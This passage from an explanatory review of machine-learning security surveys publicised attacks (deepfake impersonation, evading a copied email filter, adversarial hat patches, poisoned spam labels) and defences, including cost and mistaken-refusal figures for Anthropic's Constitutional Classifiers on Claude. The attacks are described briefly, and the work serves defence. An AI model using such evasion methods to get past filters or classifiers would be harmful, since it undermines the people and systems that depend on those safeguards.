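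Raff and colleagues also examined eight publicised attacks, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS collection, and asked what would have prevented them. In the most expensive attack, criminals obtained $77 million from a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to validate invoices. They impersonated other people using stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic computer-generated images or videos). A more accurate face matcher might not have helped much, since the images were meant to match the people being impersonated. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key to prove their identity.

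In another case, someone built a copy of the security company Proofpoint's email filter, using information that the product attached to messages, and used the copy to evade the filter. Raff and colleagues think no further remedy was necessary because other parts of the detection system still worked. Leaving that information out of the messages would also have given adversaries less to learn from. In a third case, a printed patch on a hat prevented face recognition, but the patch is so conspicuous that it could draw a guard's attention to the wearer.

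These remedies are plausible, but they are Raff and colleagues' own judgements, and nobody tested them against the original attackers. Some also stop only part of a threat. For example, Raff and colleagues suggest digitally signing each labelled training example so that the owner can detect later changes. Signatures would not have stopped the spammers who reported their own messages to Gmail as legitimate, because those labels were false from the start.

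### Lessons from a commercial product

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues describe what they learned from examining deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research, and they had full access to the systems. They do not name the product or report success rates, so outsiders cannot check their conclusions, but few researchers have had such a close view of commercial systems.

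Evtimov and colleagues found that attacks seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when the adversary knew every software component and all the model's parameters. They therefore suggest that a system stop accepting inputs and revealing its answers after several failed attempts. Such a lockout works against a thief with a stolen phone, who needs to open that particular device. It does less against spammers with thousands of accounts, unless the system's owner can tell that the accounts are connected.

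Many of the weaknesses were in the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next received data it was never meant to handle. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this.

Evtimov and colleagues also recommend inputs that are difficult to fake. An adversary who can send a file directly can replace the whole image, but one who has to fool a camera needs a physical object or a projector. Depth sensors make a convincing fake even harder to build. In video, they noticed that physical attacks tended to work in some frames and fail in others, so a classifier output that keeps changing can be a sign of an attack.

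Raff and colleagues recommend retraining a model regularly, because an attack designed for the old version may fail on the new one. Evtimov and colleagues found this hard to do quickly, because other software depended on the model's outputs following a particular pattern, and the owner sometimes had to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one had processed enough data. They had more success leaving the model unchanged and putting separate defences in front of it, which engineers could update as soon as they discovered an attack. However, defences that checked for invalid inputs were often less reliable than the models they protected, and a check that uses machine learning may itself be open to attack.

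### The price of guarding a chat model

Anthropic, which makes the chat model Claude, has reported the drawbacks of one such separate defence. The defence uses classifiers to block conversations in which someone seeks dangerous information, such as how to make chemical weapons. Its main drawbacks for the owner are the extra computation it needs and the harmless requests it refuses by mistake.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's web summary of the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, says this increase was not statistically significant. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, also from Anthropic, reports that the newer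 version adds about 1 per cent to computing and refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless queries. At these rates, mistaken refusals would fall from about 3,800 to 500 per million harmless conversations. This comparison is approximate because the older figure comes from a small sample and the newer one from a month of traffic to a different Claude model.

Much of the saving in computation came from examining only some conversations closely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate design in which a small classifier checked everything and passed about 10 per cent of traffic to a larger one. The small classifier used about a third as much computation as the large one, so the pair used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the large classifier on everything. Many false alarms were acceptable at the first check because flagged conversations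 were sent to the larger classifier rather than refused. In the final version, the first check reuses calculations that the chat model has already made while writing its answer, so it adds very little computation. The paper reports that the final system needs less than a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier from an earlier stage of the project.

A guard with so few false alarms can be worthwhile even when attacks are extremely rare. Suppose that one conversation in a million is an attack that would otherwise succeed, and that the guard stops half of these. Ignoring computing costs, a guard that wrongly refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless conversations is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than 1,000 times as much harm as a needless refusal. If it wrongly refuses 0.38 per cent, the attack would have to do more than 7,600 times as much harm. Both thresholds are easy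 to meet when the harm could include a chemical weapon, but a chatbot that only answers questions about parcel deliveries might not meet even the lower one.

### When the model itself needs strengthening

Raff and colleagues still see a role for robust models. In their case studies, these models seemed most useful after a theft had exposed the model or its data, and when the owner had to install the model on other people's computers. The antivirus company Cylance faced the second situation. Anyone could buy its product and study it, and researchers found that adding harmless-looking text to malicious files made the product accept them. An owner cannot easily limit queries or hide feedback on a computer that the adversary controls, so Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable remedies. Google's Magika suggests a third situation, in which the owner publishes the model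 voluntarily, although Google could respond by running a private version with a secret key.

Raff and colleagues also single out owners whose adversaries have unusual resources or a great deal to gain. These owners include governments, banks and companies whose models go into many other products. Raff and colleagues advise them to list the plausible attacks on each model, strengthen the models at greatest risk and reduce the remaining risk through other changes.

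The right choice can also change over time. Criminals ignore a weak model when there is an easier way in, but each improvement to the rest of the system makes the model a relatively more attractive target. Raff and colleagues therefore recommend including robustness in long-term plans even when it is not yet worth adding. The worked example in dollars showed the opposite effect, because better outside measures left less harm for the robust model to prevent. Which effect is stronger depends on whether those measures also stop attacks aimed at the model. A limit on queries can stop such attacks, but a stronger password on the company's database does not.

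### Why usable defences are scarce

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that researchers produce too few defences that an owner could deploy. Zhang classified the works cited in 16 review papers on AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 at security conferences and 1.12 to 1 at AI conferences. Apruzzese and colleagues found a similar imbalance at the four security conferences they surveyed, where only 24 of 88 papers concerned defences.

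Zhang attributes the imbalance mainly to incentives. A researcher can publish an attack that breaks one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it. An academic can often demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, whereas a working defence may require changes to a company's production system. Companies also have reasons to keep their defences secret, so more defences probably exist than have been published.

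The count depends heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. The most lopsided review cited more than 34 attack papers for every defence paper, and it was about one kind of attack. The reviews that cited more defences tended to be about a particular defence. Zhang also considers the objection that attacks deserve more attention while researchers are still learning how AI systems fail, and does not claim that the two kinds of paper should be equally common.

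Having as many defence papers as attack papers would not necessarily help owners. Zhang counts a new robust training method and a better lockout rule as one defence paper each. Raff and colleagues see a more specific gap in the lack of ready-made benchmarks for testing a defence as part of a whole system.
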